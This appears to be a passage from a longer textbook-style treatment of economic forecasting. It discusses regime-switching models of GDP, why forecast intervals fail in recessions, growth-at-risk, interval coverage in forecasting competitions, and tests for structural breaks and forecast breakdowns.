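In a hypothetical economy, quarterly growth averages 0.9 percent in expansions and −0.8 percent in recessions, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points around each average. An expansion has a 5 percent chance of ending each quarter, and a recession has Hamilton's 78 percent chance of continuing. After a long expansion, a quarter of zero growth raises the probability that a recession has begun from 5 percent to only 7 percent. Growth of −0.4 percent raises it to 53 percent, and growth of −0.8 percent raises it to 94 percent.

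A linear model's forecasts cannot change unevenly like this. The best-fitting AR(1) for this economy has a φ of 0.46, so its next forecast falls by 0.46 points for every point that growth falls. If growth is zero instead of 0.9, the AR(1) forecast drops by 0.42 points and the switching forecast by only 0.09. If growth is −0.8 instead of zero, the AR(1) forecast drops by 0.37 points and the switching forecast by 1.09.

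Hamilton shows that the best linear forecast for such an economy comes from an ARMA(1,1), a member of the ARIMA family. The forecast errors are uncorrelated, so the usual check for correlation in the residuals would not reveal the two regimes.

### A forecast made of two distributions

At the end of a long expansion, next quarter's growth has a 95 percent chance of coming from a normal distribution around 0.9 and a 5 percent chance of coming from one around −0.8. The combination, called a mixture, has a mean of 0.815, a standard deviation of 0.62 and a long lower tail. The chance of growth below −1 percent is about 1.7 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for a single normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation.

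The mixture's 95 percent interval runs from about −0.8 to 1.9 percent. About 2.5 percent of outcomes fall below it, and nearly all of these come from the 5 percent of cases in which a recession starts. About half of first recession quarters therefore fall below the interval even though the model is exactly right. The interval still covers 95 percent of outcomes overall because it covers 97 percent of expansion quarters. A 99 percent interval would extend down to −1.4 percent and miss about one in ten first recession quarters.

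The AR(1) does only slightly worse. Starting from growth of 0.9 percent, its interval runs from −0.7 to 2.2 percent, and 57 percent of first recession quarters fall below it. The interval is this wide because the data used to fit the AR(1) include recessions, which raise its estimate of σ to 0.73.

The regimes matter more over a whole year, since a recession that begins will probably continue. The chance that output falls by 4 percent or more over the next four quarters is about one in 190 under the switching model and one in 690 under the AR(1). Both are far above the one in 15 million of the earlier growth example, whose σ of 0.5 did not allow for recessions. Most of the increase from that example comes from fitting the model to data that contain recessions, and a much smaller part comes from letting it switch.

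### How much switching improves the forecasts

The table shows both models during a four-quarter recession in the same economy. Growth in every quarter equals the average for its regime, so there are no ordinary shocks.

| Quarter | Growth | Chance of recession before the quarter | Switching forecast | Error | AR(1) forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession 1 | −0.8 | 5% | 0.81 | −1.61 | 0.73 | −1.53 |
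| Recession 2 | −0.8 | 74% | −0.36 | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.74 |
| Recession 3 | −0.8 | 78% | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.06 | −0.74 |
| Recession 4 | −0.8 | 78% | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.06 | −0.74 |
| Recovery 1 | 0.9 | 78% | −0.42 | 1.32 | −0.06 | 0.96 |
| Recovery 2 | 0.9 | 6% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.17 |

The switching model forecasts slightly worse than the AR(1) in the first quarter, clearly better in the next three, and worse again when the recovery starts. Its squared errors over the six quarters sum to 4.9, the same as the AR(1)'s to one decimal place. The switching forecast is the best possible one for this economy, so it must have the smaller average squared error over many recessions and expansions with ordinary shocks, but the improvement does not come at the turning points.

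American data separate the regimes less clearly. The two means are 3.4 standard deviations apart in the example but 1.5 apart in Hamilton's estimates from GDP alone. Suppose a forecaster using those estimates is certain the economy is expanding, and growth then falls to the recession average and stays there. The estimated probability of recession is 22 percent after one quarter, 48 percent after two and 68 percent after three. The average recession in these estimates lasts slightly less than four quarters, so it is nearly over by the time the forecaster is fairly sure it has begun. However, Hamilton's sample includes the volatile decades before 1984, and the same fall in growth would be a clearer signal in a calmer economy.

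Hamilton has published a recession index from this model every quarter since 2005, without later revision, and it has matched the NBER's dates closely. Each reading also uses GDP for the following quarter, so it appears four months after the quarter it describes. The index is good evidence that GDP has two recognisable phases, but because of this delay it does not show that the start of a recession can be detected from GDP in time to forecast it.

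The parameters may also be less reliable than the close match with the NBER's dates suggests. *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model* reports two other sets of parameters that fit the original data better, and neither divides the quarters into recessions and expansions. With a longer sample, no parameters near Hamilton's original values fit well, and a model with three regimes is more robust. Eo and Kim object to the assumption that every recession has the same average growth rate. Under that assumption, a forecaster who had recognised a recession in mid-2008 would still have expected an average one.

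Recoveries have changed as well. *Facts and Challenges from the Great Recession for Forecasting and Macroeconomic Modeling* (Ng and Wright, 2013) finds that annualised GDP growth in the first two quarters after a recession averaged 6.8 percent from 1960 to 1983, but only 2.3 percent from 1984 to 2012. A third regime for fast recoveries, which some economists had added to the model, would have made forecasts for late 2009 too high.

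Ng and Wright accept that two regimes describe GDP growth well, but see little other evidence of non-linear behaviour in aggregate data. They also show that such evidence is hard to find, because a linear VAR often reproduced the average response to a shock reasonably well in simulated economies with non-linear features.

### Warnings in interest rates

GDP growth has given little warning of recessions. In Ng and Wright's data for the three recessions since 1984, annualised growth averaged 2.6 percent over the four quarters up to the peak, only slightly below the 1960–2012 average of 3.1 percent. Interest rates look more promising as predictors because they reflect what lenders expect.

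Ng and Wright tested two interest-rate spreads. The term spread is the ten-year Treasury yield minus the three-month rate, and it tends to turn negative when the Federal Reserve tightens policy. The credit spread is the extra yield investors demand on corporate bonds. Ng and Wright added each spread to an autoregression for GDP growth, re-estimated the equation on a moving window of 40 quarters, and compared its forecasts with those of the autoregression alone.

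The term spread considerably improved forecasts four quarters ahead around 1980, but made forecasts worse in later years. The credit spread reduced accuracy around 1990 and improved it in the 2000s, mostly at short horizons. It widened sharply in late 2007 and early 2008, which was a warning, but forecasts that used it did not predict the size of the fall in output in autumn 2008.

Ng and Wright attribute the change to different causes of recession. The Federal Reserve brought on the recessions of the early 1980s by raising interest rates to reduce inflation, whereas the 2007–09 recession grew out of debt and a housing boom. Ng and Wright also attribute the milder recessions of 1990–91 and 2001 to financial causes, and find that all three had slow recoveries. In the first eight quarters of expansions, employment grew by an average of 3.5 percent a year between 1949 and 1982, but by only 0.2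 percent after 1982. With only three recessions in the later group, it is hard to separate the effect of their financial origins from other changes since the 1980s.

To use the credit spread, a forecaster in 2006 would have had to know that it was about to become useful. Ng and Wright find that the spread helped more when the financial sector was larger and when households and firms had more debt relative to their assets, which could have been a clue. But debt had been rising for decades while financial markets were also changing, so the result may only reflect a common trend. In her survey *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, Rossi (2021) also stresses that the predictors useful in the crisis were different from those useful in normal times.

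Ng and Wright also tested how quickly simple rules would have recognised recessions, using the data available at the time. They estimated the probability of recession from one or two predictors and declared a recession once that probability had exceeded 65 percent for two quarters in a row.

| Predictor | Recession of July 1990–March 1991 | Recession of March–November 2001 | Recession of December 2007–June 2009 |
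|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production and employment | August 1992 | Missed | May 2009 |
| Forecasters' probability of falling GDP | February 1991 | Missed | February 2009 |
| Forecasters' estimate of industrial production | February 1991 | November 2001 | November 2008 |
| Term spread | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Credit spread | Missed | February 2002 | February 2009 |
| NBER announcement | April 1991 | November 2001 | December 2008 |

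The earliest signal of the 2007–09 recession came eleven months after it began, and it relied on a survey of human forecasters. Waiting for the recession probability to exceed 65 percent for two quarters reduces false alarms but delays the signal. The results therefore show how long it takes to be confident of a recession, but not whether the probability rose by a smaller amount earlier.

A smaller rise would still help, though it would improve the interval more than the point forecast. If an outside series raises the probability of recession next quarter from 5 to 30 percent in the example, the forecast falls only from 0.81 to 0.39, still far above the recession average of −0.8. But the bottom of the 95 percent interval falls from −0.8 to −1.5, and the share of first recession quarters below it drops from about half to 8 percent. By March 2008, the economists in the *Wall Street Journal*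 survey thought a recession more likely than not, which was enough warning to widen an interval in this way.

### Growth-at-risk

Growth-at-risk is a method for estimating this kind of downside risk without defining regimes. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone set it out in *Vulnerable Growth* (2019). They use quantile regression, which estimates a chosen point of the distribution instead of its average. For the 5 percent quantile, the equation is

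Q₅(yₜ₊ₕ) = a + b·yₜ + c·Fₜ

Here Q₅ is the level that growth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, and Fₜ is an index of financial conditions that rises when credit becomes scarce or expensive. The statistician chooses a, b and c to minimise the weighted sum of the absolute errors, with a weight of 0.95 on outcomes below the line and 0.05 on those above it. A line with about 5 percent of outcomes below it minimises this sum. Repeating the calculation for other quantiles, each with its own coefficients, describes the whole distribution.

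In an ordinary linear regression where the distribution of shocks is constant, tighter credit lowers every quantile of growth by the same amount, so the interval shifts without widening. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone found that in US data the lower quantiles fall steeply when financial conditions tighten, while the upper ones hardly move. The interval is therefore narrow in calm times and stretches downward under financial stress. Bekaert and colleagues, using only growth and inflation data, found that the risk of large negative demand shocks rises sharply in recessions, which is compatible with this result.

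Critics doubt that the method provides usable warnings. In *When Is Growth at Risk?*, Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin, Ricco and colleagues (2020) found that financial variables add little to short-term forecasts of the distribution of growth, and that GDP data do not allow precise estimates of anything beyond that distribution's mean. None of the predictors they tried gave a reliable warning of tail risk.

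*Backtesting Global Growth-at-Risk* (Brownlees and Souza, 2021) compared out-of-sample forecasts for 24 countries. GARCH models, in which the variance of the next shock depends on the size of recent ones, were about as accurate as quantile regressions with financial conditions, and if anything more accurate. A GARCH model can run on GDP alone, so this result counts against the claim that the warning lies in other series. However, the model's interval can widen only after the first large miss, so it offers no protection in the quarter when a recession starts.

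### Accuracy in recessions and expansions

*Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time* (Siliverstovs, 2017) summarises Chauvet and Potter's comparison of US growth forecasts by phase of the business cycle from 1992 to 2010. In expansions, no model clearly beat an AR(2).

In recessions, every model had larger errors, and only two sets of forecasts were significantly better than the AR(2)'s. One came from Blue Chip, a survey of professional forecasters, and the other from an autoregression that also used a factor model with switching regimes. A switching model of GDP alone did not significantly improve on the AR(2), and the VARs did worse. Among the models, only the one that combined regimes with extra series gave a significant improvement.

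Siliverstovs ran a similar test on 107 quarters from 1985 to 2011, 14 of them in recessions, using the figures available at the time. The table gives the RMSFE in percentage points at annual rates. The early forecasts were made in the first week of the quarter and the late ones in the week after it ended, before its GDP was published.

| Method | Expansions, early | Expansions, late | Recessions, early | Recessions, late |
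|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 1.71 | 1.71 | 4.56 | 4.50 |
| AR(2) | 1.71 | 1.69 | 4.34 | 3.73 |
| With survey of factory orders | 1.68 | 1.59 | 4.01 | 2.37 |
| With payroll employment | 1.73 | 1.70 | 4.13 | 2.57 |
| With housing starts | 1.76 | 2.00 | 3.95 | 2.64 |
| With share prices | 1.72 | 1.67 | 4.27 | 3.65 |
| With ten-year Treasury yield | 1.67 | 1.63 | 4.61 | 3.88 |

At the start of a recession quarter, the best single indicator reduced the AR(2)'s error by only 9 percent. By the end of the quarter, the best one reduced it by 36 percent. Most of the benefit of extra series therefore came from measuring a fall in output that had already happened, rather than from warning of it. That measurement is still useful to a central bank, which would otherwise wait weeks for the GDP figures.

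Housing starts were the best early indicator in recessions, but they helped only in the one that began in 2007. Forecasts that used them were far too low in the recovery. Models that pooled several monthly indicators did better than a combination of single-indicator forecasts, which severely underestimated the depth of that recession.

*Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters* (Siliverstovs and Wochner, 2020), a Bank of Latvia study, compares a model with five common factors to an AR(4) for each of 216 US series from 1985 to 2018.

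| | One quarter ahead, expansions | One quarter ahead, recessions | Four quarters ahead, expansions | Four quarters ahead, recessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series for which the factor model was better | 39% | 62% | 25% | 69% |
| Median RMSFE relative to the AR(4) | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 0.91 |

The pattern is broad, but the typical improvement in recessions is only 5 percent one quarter ahead and 9 percent four quarters ahead. Forecasts of output and employment improved most, while those of house-building, prices and share prices often did not improve. Siliverstovs and Wochner used revised data, and for the four-quarter horizon they counted the first three quarters after each recession as part of the recession. *Forecasting GDP growth with NIPA aggregates* reports gains from a simpler source, the components of GDP. Forecasts using consumer spending, or the sum of consumption, fixed investment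 and government purchases, beat an AR(2) up to three quarters ahead, most visibly in recessions, but the gains were small at four quarters.

Recent studies still favour different models for different phases of the business cycle. Hlouskova and Fortin (2026), in *Regime-Dependent Nowcasting of the Austrian Economy*, estimated growth in the current quarter from monthly data and found strong evidence that letting the equation differ between good and bad times improves accuracy. Industrial production mattered more in bad times, and firms' own production expectations mattered more in good ones. They identified the regime from published indicators, such as an economic sentiment index, rather than inferring it from GDP. They used revised data and deliberately did not design their models for the Covid period, so the results provide little evidence about an exceptional recession.

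*Macroeconomic forecasting during recessions and expansions in the US and the euro area* (Čapek, Chalmovianský and Reichel) compared 13 models and found that none was best overall. Simple models did well in stable periods, while models with frictions in lending or more detailed labour markets did better in recessions. To benefit from this, a forecaster would need to know which phase was coming. Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2025) avoid this choice by adding an estimated probability of recession to an AR(1) and publishing two forecasts, one for an expansion and one for a recession.

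Scoring forecasts by phase also sorts them by their outcomes, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* examines the risks of doing this. *Systematic errors in growth expectations over the business cycle* cites evidence that the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts are too high in recessions and too low in expansions, and that the two biases cancel over the whole period. In the hypothetical economy, even the best possible forecasts would show this pattern. Late in an expansion, the best forecast of growth is 0.815 percent, which is 1.6 points too high if a recession starts and 0.085 points too low if it does not. The two errors cancel when weighted by their probabilities of 5 and 95 percent. A correct model can therefore produce forecasts that are too high in every recession, and removing this bias without new information would require forecasting too little growth in the other 95 percent of quarters.

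## The view that the intervals were already too narrow

Well before 2008, statisticians had found that 95 percent intervals usually contain fewer than 95 percent of outcomes, even in ordinary years. If they are right, the intervals fail in recessions partly because they were already too narrow. The usual formula allows for future shocks but treats everything else as known.

### What the formula leaves out

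Chatfield lists sources of error that the interval formula leaves out, including error in the estimated parameters. Leaving out this error lowers the interval's coverage, but the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. Chatfield thinks it matters mainly with fewer than about 50 observations, especially if the model has many parameters and the forecast horizon is long.

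Choosing the model on the same data can have a larger effect. Forecasters often try many models, keep the one that fits best, and then calculate the interval as if they had known the right model all along. The chosen model fits well partly by chance, so its residuals are smaller than the errors it will make on new data. Faraway and Chatfield fitted neural networks to a much-used series of airline data. The one-step errors on new data typically had about twice the standard deviation of the errors in the fitting sample. A 95 percent interval based on the residuals would then cover only 67 percent of outcomes. The ratio was larger for networks with more parameters, so the problem should be much smaller for an ARIMA model with two or three parameters.

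All the models a forecaster tries may be wrong. Chatfield cites Draper's study of ten econometric models for predicting the oil price from data up to 1980. Their forecasts for 1990 often differed widely, and the actual price fell outside all ten intervals. The usual interval allows only for uncertainty about the future within the chosen model, to which Draper attributed about 20 percent of the total forecast variance. If the errors are normal, a 95 percent interval based on a fifth of the variance covers about 62 percent of outcomes.

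Chatfield's list also includes changes in the economy, such as those after the 1973 oil crisis. This part of the statisticians' case overlaps with the earlier explanations based on location shifts and larger shocks. But the statisticians also argue that poor estimates and wrong models make intervals too narrow even when the economy does not change.

### Omissions that matter more at long horizons

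If the forecaster in the growth example estimates average growth from 92 quarters of data, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. This hardly matters for next quarter's forecast, but the same error enters the forecast for every later quarter, so its effect on total growth is roughly proportional to the horizon h. The quarterly shocks partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of h. Estimating the mean therefore increases the error variance by a fraction of about h/n, where n is the number of quarters in the sample. The increase is about 4 percent at one year and over 40 percent at ten years.

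A wrong decision about differencing reduces coverage far more. Suppose a series is a random walk, but the forecaster fits a stationary AR(1) with a φ of 0.9, and the last observation equals the model's mean, so that both models give the same flat forecast. The true error variance h steps ahead is hσ², while the variance in the forecaster's formula levels off at 5.3σ². The table shows the actual coverage of a 95 percent interval after each mistake.

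| Quarters ahead | Average growth estimated from 92 quarters | Random walk treated as an AR(1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9% | 95% |
| 4 | 94.5% | 91% |
| 20 | 92% | 68% |
| 40 | 90% | 52% |

A simulation in freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) also found intervals that were too narrow. It generated 10,000 series of 100 observations from an ARIMA(1,1,1) process, fitted models to the first 90 observations and tested forecasts on the last 10. With the correct p, d and q, the 80 and 95 percent intervals contained the test values only slightly less often than they should. When a program chose p, d and q from the data, coverage was noticeably lower and the shortfall grew with the horizon, probably because the program sometimes chose the wrong amount of differencing. Coverage should be worse for real series, since the simulated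 ones all came from an unchanging ARIMA process.

These omissions do little to explain misses over a few quarters. By 2009Q2, US GDP was 5.5 standard deviations below Shi's forecast from 2007Q4. Allowing for the error in estimated average growth reduces that gap only to 5.4.

### Coverage in the forecasting competitions

The best evidence on how often forecast intervals ordinarily contain the outcome comes from the M-competitions, which Spyros Makridakis organised to compare forecasting methods. The first used 1,001 time series. *Confidence intervals: An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* (Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues, 1987) found that the intervals contained about the right share of the observations used to fit the models, but that far more observations fell outside them in forecasting than theory predicted, for the great majority of series, horizons and methods.

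In *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, Gardner (1988) tested exponential smoothing, which forecasts from weighted averages of past values, on the same series. To test the forecasts, Gardner held back the last 6 observations of each annual series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series. Intervals of 1.96 standard deviations of the fitted errors on either side of the forecast contained 78.2 percent of outcomes instead of 95 percent. Coverage fell from 86.2 percent one period ahead to 71.8 percent six periods ahead. Coverage was similar for ARMA models, at about 80 percent in a study by Lusk and Belhadjali of 111 of the series.

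For those 111 series, Gardner also sorted the results by the number of observations used for fitting.

| Observations used for fitting | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 57.3% |
| 20–29 | 80.0% |
| 30–39 | 81.4% |
| 40–49 | 76.0% |
| 50–59 | 80.1% |
| 60 or more | 79.8% |

Coverage stays near 80 percent from 20 observations onwards, whereas it would keep improving with longer samples if poor parameter estimates were the main problem. Gardner argues that coverage is low because many series changed direction after the forecasts were made. In one quarterly series whose trend changed sharply, only three of the eight outcomes fell inside the interval.

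Later results are mixed. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* reports that 95 percent intervals from exponential smoothing models covered 71 to 87 percent of outcomes. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the fourth competition, which scored both point forecasts and intervals for 100,000 series. *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the standard exponential smoothing intervals covered about 84 percent of outcomes for yearly series but came within two points of 95 percent for quarterly and monthly ones. The competition's winning method came within about half a point of 95 percent at all three frequencies, so intervals don't have to be too narrow.

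Automatically chosen ARIMA models had worse intervals than exponential smoothing in this competition, although their point forecasts were equally accurate. The score for a 95 percent interval is its width plus 40 times the distance of any outcome outside it. This total is divided by the typical change in the series, and lower scores are better. ARIMA scored 18.5 and exponential smoothing 15.0. For 80 percent intervals, which are less sensitive to extreme outcomes, the scores were much closer, at 9.0 and 8.6. Chatfield recommends 90 or 80 percent intervals to avoid relying on the tails of the distribution.

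Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, examined about two million residuals from the quarterly series. The normal distribution fitted well within two standard deviations of zero, but the tails were heavier, with more large residuals than it predicts. To imitate the yearly series, they simulated growth with an additional large shock in about 1 percent of periods.

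The M4 organisers hid the names and dates of the series, which ended at different times. Intervals can have good average coverage over thousands of such series and still have poor coverage for the few that were entering a recession.

### Forecasts over decades

Simple models can also have about the right coverage over long periods. In the Cleveland Fed working paper *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) tested such models on 136 annual series for ten variables, including GDP growth, inflation and interest rates, in up to 18 countries. Most series start in the 1870s. They fitted each model to the first 48 years, forecast the average value over the next 10, 25 or 50 years, and then moved the forecast origin forward a year at a time.

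Their intervals should cover 68 percent of outcomes. The table gives the median coverage across series, separating those that seem to return to a stable mean from those, such as interest rates, that may not.

| Years ahead | AR(1), stationary series | Random walk, stationary series | AR(1), non-stationary series | Random walk, non-stationary series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 95% | 55% | 70% |
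| 25 | 66% | 98% | 40% | 72% |
| 50 | 54% | 100% | 31% | 78% |

For stationary series, the AR(1)'s coverage was close to 68 percent at 10 and 25 years, even though the test period includes the Depression and the Second World War. The random walk's intervals were far too wide for these series. For non-stationary series, the random walk did well and the AR(1)'s intervals were too narrow, so coverage again depended heavily on differencing. Coverage also varied between series. For stationary series, the middle half of the AR(1)'s coverage rates ranged from 61 to 80 percent at 10 years and from 28 to 80 percent at 50 years. Lunsford and West found no model reliable at 50 years.

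These results provide little evidence about 95 percent intervals in a recession. Lunsford and West chose 68 percent intervals because even 150 years of data contain too few extreme outcomes to test the tails. Each series has at most ten non-overlapping ten-year periods, and averaging growth over ten years smooths out most of a six-quarter slump.

Chudý, Karmakar and Wu (2019), in *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series*, say that standard intervals from ARMA models with changing volatility are often too narrow, for much the same reasons Chatfield gives. They also note that in January 2000 the US Congressional Budget Office allowed for an average recession in the following ten years. The recession that began in 2007 was much worse than average.

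### Average coverage and clustered misses

The simplest coverage test counts the misses. If x of n outcomes fall outside a 95 percent interval, the test statistic is

LR = 2{x ln[x/(0.05n)] + (n − x) ln[(n − x)/(0.95n)]}

where ln is the natural logarithm. The statistic is zero if exactly 5 percent of outcomes are misses, and a value above 3.84 rejects correct coverage at the 5 percent significance level. In 100 quarters, 9 misses give 2.8 and 10 misses give 4.1, so an interval passes with anything from 2 to 9 misses. If the true coverage is only 90 percent, the test detects the problem about 55 percent of the time.

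A 95 percent interval can have the right coverage on average and still fail in recessions. Suppose recessions fill 12 percent of quarters, and the interval covers 99 percent of expansion quarters and 66 percent of recession quarters. Overall coverage is 0.88 × 99 + 0.12 × 66, or about 95 percent. In 200 quarters, there would be about two misses in 176 expansion quarters and eight in 24 recession quarters. The interval would pass the counting test because ten misses in 200 quarters is the expected 5 percent.

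Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, criticises testing only average coverage. Correct conditional coverage requires a 5 percent chance of a miss, an outcome outside the interval, every time, given what the forecaster knows when making the forecast. The interval should therefore be wider in volatile times, and a miss in one quarter should not make a miss in the next more likely. A statistician can test whether misses are related in this way by comparing the miss rate after a miss with the miss rate after a success.

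If each recession quarter has a 78 percent chance of leading to another, the interval in the example misses 22 percent of the time after a miss and 4 percent of the time after a success. About two of the ten misses in 200 quarters would directly follow another. The clustering statistic would then be about 3.0, still below 3.84, so even 50 years of data may be too few to detect such a large difference. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, also find Christoffersen's test unsuitable when volatility follows a regular cycle, as it does within a trading day, and use a regression-based test instead.

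Conditional coverage does not require 95 percent coverage in every recession, because the forecaster does not know in advance when one will start. In the regime-switching example, about half of first recession quarters fell below the interval even though the model was correct. Repeated misses are harder to reconcile with conditional coverage. GDP fell outside Shi's one-quarter-ahead intervals in four of the six quarters from 2008Q1 to 2009Q2, including three in a row. Average coverage over a 25-year period would still have been 96 percent if the intervals had contained GDP in all the other quarters.

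### How much of the 2008 miss this explains

One miss proves little, because even correct 95 percent intervals have a 64 percent chance of at least one miss in 20 independent quarters. If actual coverage is 86 percent, as in Gardner's one-period-ahead forecasts, that chance rises to 95 percent.

Intervals that covered 86 percent of outcomes instead of 95 would not explain the size of the misses. If errors are normal, that coverage means the true standard deviation is about a third larger than the forecaster thinks. US GDP in 2008Q4 was 5.6 of Shi's standard deviations below the forecast. The larger standard deviation raises the chance of an outcome that low from one in 93 million to only about one in 90,000.

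Using the wrong model explains more of the miss. If Shi had modelled GDP in logarithms, the same miss would have been about 3.3 standard deviations. If the true standard deviation is again a third larger, the chance of a miss that large is about one in 155 per quarter, or once in 40 years. This could account for one very bad quarter, but not for several large misses in the same direction. An error of 0.07 points in estimated average growth is tiny compared with the bias of −1.19 points a quarter in the location shift example.

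Gardner also tried intervals of about 4.5 standard deviations on the competition data, and 1.4 percent of one-period-ahead outcomes still fell outside them. If the errors had been normal and the only problem had been that the ordinary intervals were a third too narrow, the figure would have been about 0.07 percent. Some series must therefore have had sudden changes, very large shocks or badly wrong models. The statisticians' case can't explain misses of that size without the other explanations.

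The New York Fed staff's range for 2008 is a useful comparison because the staff based it on past forecast errors. Lee and Scholtes (2013) note that the traditional method of calculating intervals assumes the model is correct, whereas past forecast errors already include the effects of poor estimates and wrong models. Even so, growth in 2008 was about 2.2 standard deviations below the staff's forecast according to the first published figure, and 4.7 below according to the data available in 2011.

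## Whether the economy's behaviour changed in 2008

If mean growth fell in 2008, a model fitted to later data should have a lower μ than one fitted to earlier data. If the shocks were only larger, μ and φ stayed the same and σ rose. There are tests for such changes, but a recession provides very few observations, and many of the tests respond to larger shocks as well as to a shifted mean.

### Testing for a break in the parameters

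The economist Gregory Chow published the best-known test in 1960. The researcher names a possible break date in advance, then fits the model three times: to all the data, to the data before the date, and to the data after it. The two separate fits always leave less unexplained variation, because they have twice as many parameters to adjust. The test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

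F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared residuals from the single fit, S₁ and S₂ are the sums from the separate fits, k is the number of parameters, and n is the number of observations. A large F is evidence of a break.

Suppose the growth example has 92 normal quarters followed by four unusual ones, and the forecaster knows φ and tests only for a change in the mean. The table shows how often a test at the 5 percent level would reject a constant mean.

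| What happened | Test assumes σ is constant | Test re-estimates σ from the four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean growth falls from 0.7 to −1.0 percent | over 99% | 87% |
| Mean growth falls from 0.7 to 0 percent | 48% | 28% |
| Mean unchanged, σ doubles | 30% | 5% |

The usual version of the test detects a huge shift almost every time there is one, but it also gives a false positive in 30 percent of cases where only the shocks have grown. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, warn that a change in variance can severely distort break tests. Re-estimating σ from four residuals removes the false positives, but the estimate is so poor that the test then misses most moderate shifts.

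Chow's test is also valid only if the researcher chose the date without looking at the data, which is rarely true of 2008. In 1993, Donald Andrews proposed calculating the statistic at every eligible date and keeping the largest value. The largest of many values is often high by chance, so the critical value has to be higher. For a change in one parameter, it rises from 3.84 to about 8.7. In the example, the chance of detecting that mean growth had fallen to zero would drop from 48 percent to roughly 20 percent.

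Researchers don't usually test for a break near either end of the sample, because too few observations would fall on one side. They often exclude the first and last 15 percent of the sample. With that exclusion and data starting in 1985, they could not have tested for a break in 2008Q1 until the figures for 2012Q1 arrived, almost three years after the recession ended.

By then the recovery would have made the change harder to detect. If mean growth in the example falls to −1.0 percent for six quarters and then returns to 0.7, Andrews's test would detect the change about half the time in early 2012 but only about one time in five by mid-2015, because the test compares the years before 2008 with an average of bad and normal quarters. Casini and Perron mention that single-break tests have trouble detecting this pattern, in which a second break returns the parameters to their original values.

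Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks. For a given number of breaks, a computer finds the dates that minimise the sum of squared residuals, and the researcher tests whether allowing more breaks improves the fit enough. Allowing several breaks avoids mixing the recession with the recovery. However, researchers must set a minimum length for each segment. The recession's six quarters are just under 5 percent of a sample from 1985 to mid-2015, and 5 percent is about the smallest minimum in common use.

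### Breaks were common before 2008

Economists had found many apparent breaks in calmer times. In *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, Stock and Watson (1996) tested 76 monthly postwar US series. They fitted models to each series alone and to each series paired with every other, which gave 5,700 two-variable relationships. They found substantial instability in a significant fraction of both kinds of model.

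This supports Clements and Hendry's assumption that economies shift often. It is weaker evidence about 2008, since a test that rejects stability in ordinary decades will probably reject it in a recession too, whether or not the recession was unusual. The sample also includes the start of the Great Moderation, so some of the apparent breaks may be changes in variance.

Knowing about the instability didn't help much either. Stock and Watson also compared forecasts from 16 models, several of which adapted to recent data. In the 1994 working paper of the same title, they report that adaptive models, especially those with drifting coefficients, had limited success in beating models with fixed coefficients.

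### Testing the forecasts instead

A forecaster may care less about the parameters than about whether the forecasts have become worse. Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a forecast breakdown as out-of-sample performance significantly worse than in-sample performance. Their test has four steps:

1. Divide the data at some date, fit the model to the earlier part, and calculate its average loss there. The loss is usually the squared error.
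2. Forecast each later period and subtract the in-sample average from the loss. The difference is the surprise loss.
3. Average the surprise losses. If the model forecasts as well as it fitted, the average should be close to zero.
4. Divide the average by its standard error:

t = √n × (average surprise loss) / s

Here n is the number of forecasts and s measures how much the surprise losses vary, allowing for correlation between them. If there has been no breakdown, t is approximately standard normal, so a value above 1.645 is evidence of a breakdown at the 5 percent level.

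In the growth example, the average in-sample loss is 0.5², or 0.25. The earlier four-quarter recession had errors of −1.7 and then −1.19 three times, so its surprise losses are 2.64 and then 1.17 three times. If losses in all other quarters are normal, t is about 2.35 over a two-year test period, 1.84 over five years and 1.61 over ten. These figures ignore correlation, which would lower t. The ten-year test does not detect a breakdown, even though all four outcomes fell below their 95 percent intervals.

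Casini (2018), in *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure under a Continuous Record Asymptotic*, objects that a test based on long averages may miss a temporary failure, such as when a model forecasts well in the Great Moderation, badly from 2007 to 2012 and well again afterwards. Casini would call such an episode an instability, however short, if knowing about it would have led a forecaster to reconsider the model.

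A deeper recession would barely raise t, because larger losses raise s as well as the average. Even if the recession's surprise losses were a hundred times larger, t over ten years would rise only to 1.93. Casini instead divides the test period into short blocks and looks for the largest jump in average surprise loss between neighbouring blocks. In the example, the average surprise loss in the recession year is about six standard errors above that in a normal year, if the standard error is calculated from the normal quarters.

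Casini and Perron point out that, when the forecaster fits the model only once, Giacomini and Rossi's test amounts to a test for a change in average loss at a known date. The forecaster therefore has to choose the dividing date, and the test loses power if the deterioration starts at another time. Choosing the date well requires some idea of when the model was stable, which the test is supposed to establish. Casini and Perron describe versions that search over both the dividing date and the date of the deterioration. In simulations by Perron and Yamamoto, some of these kept their power when there were several changes.

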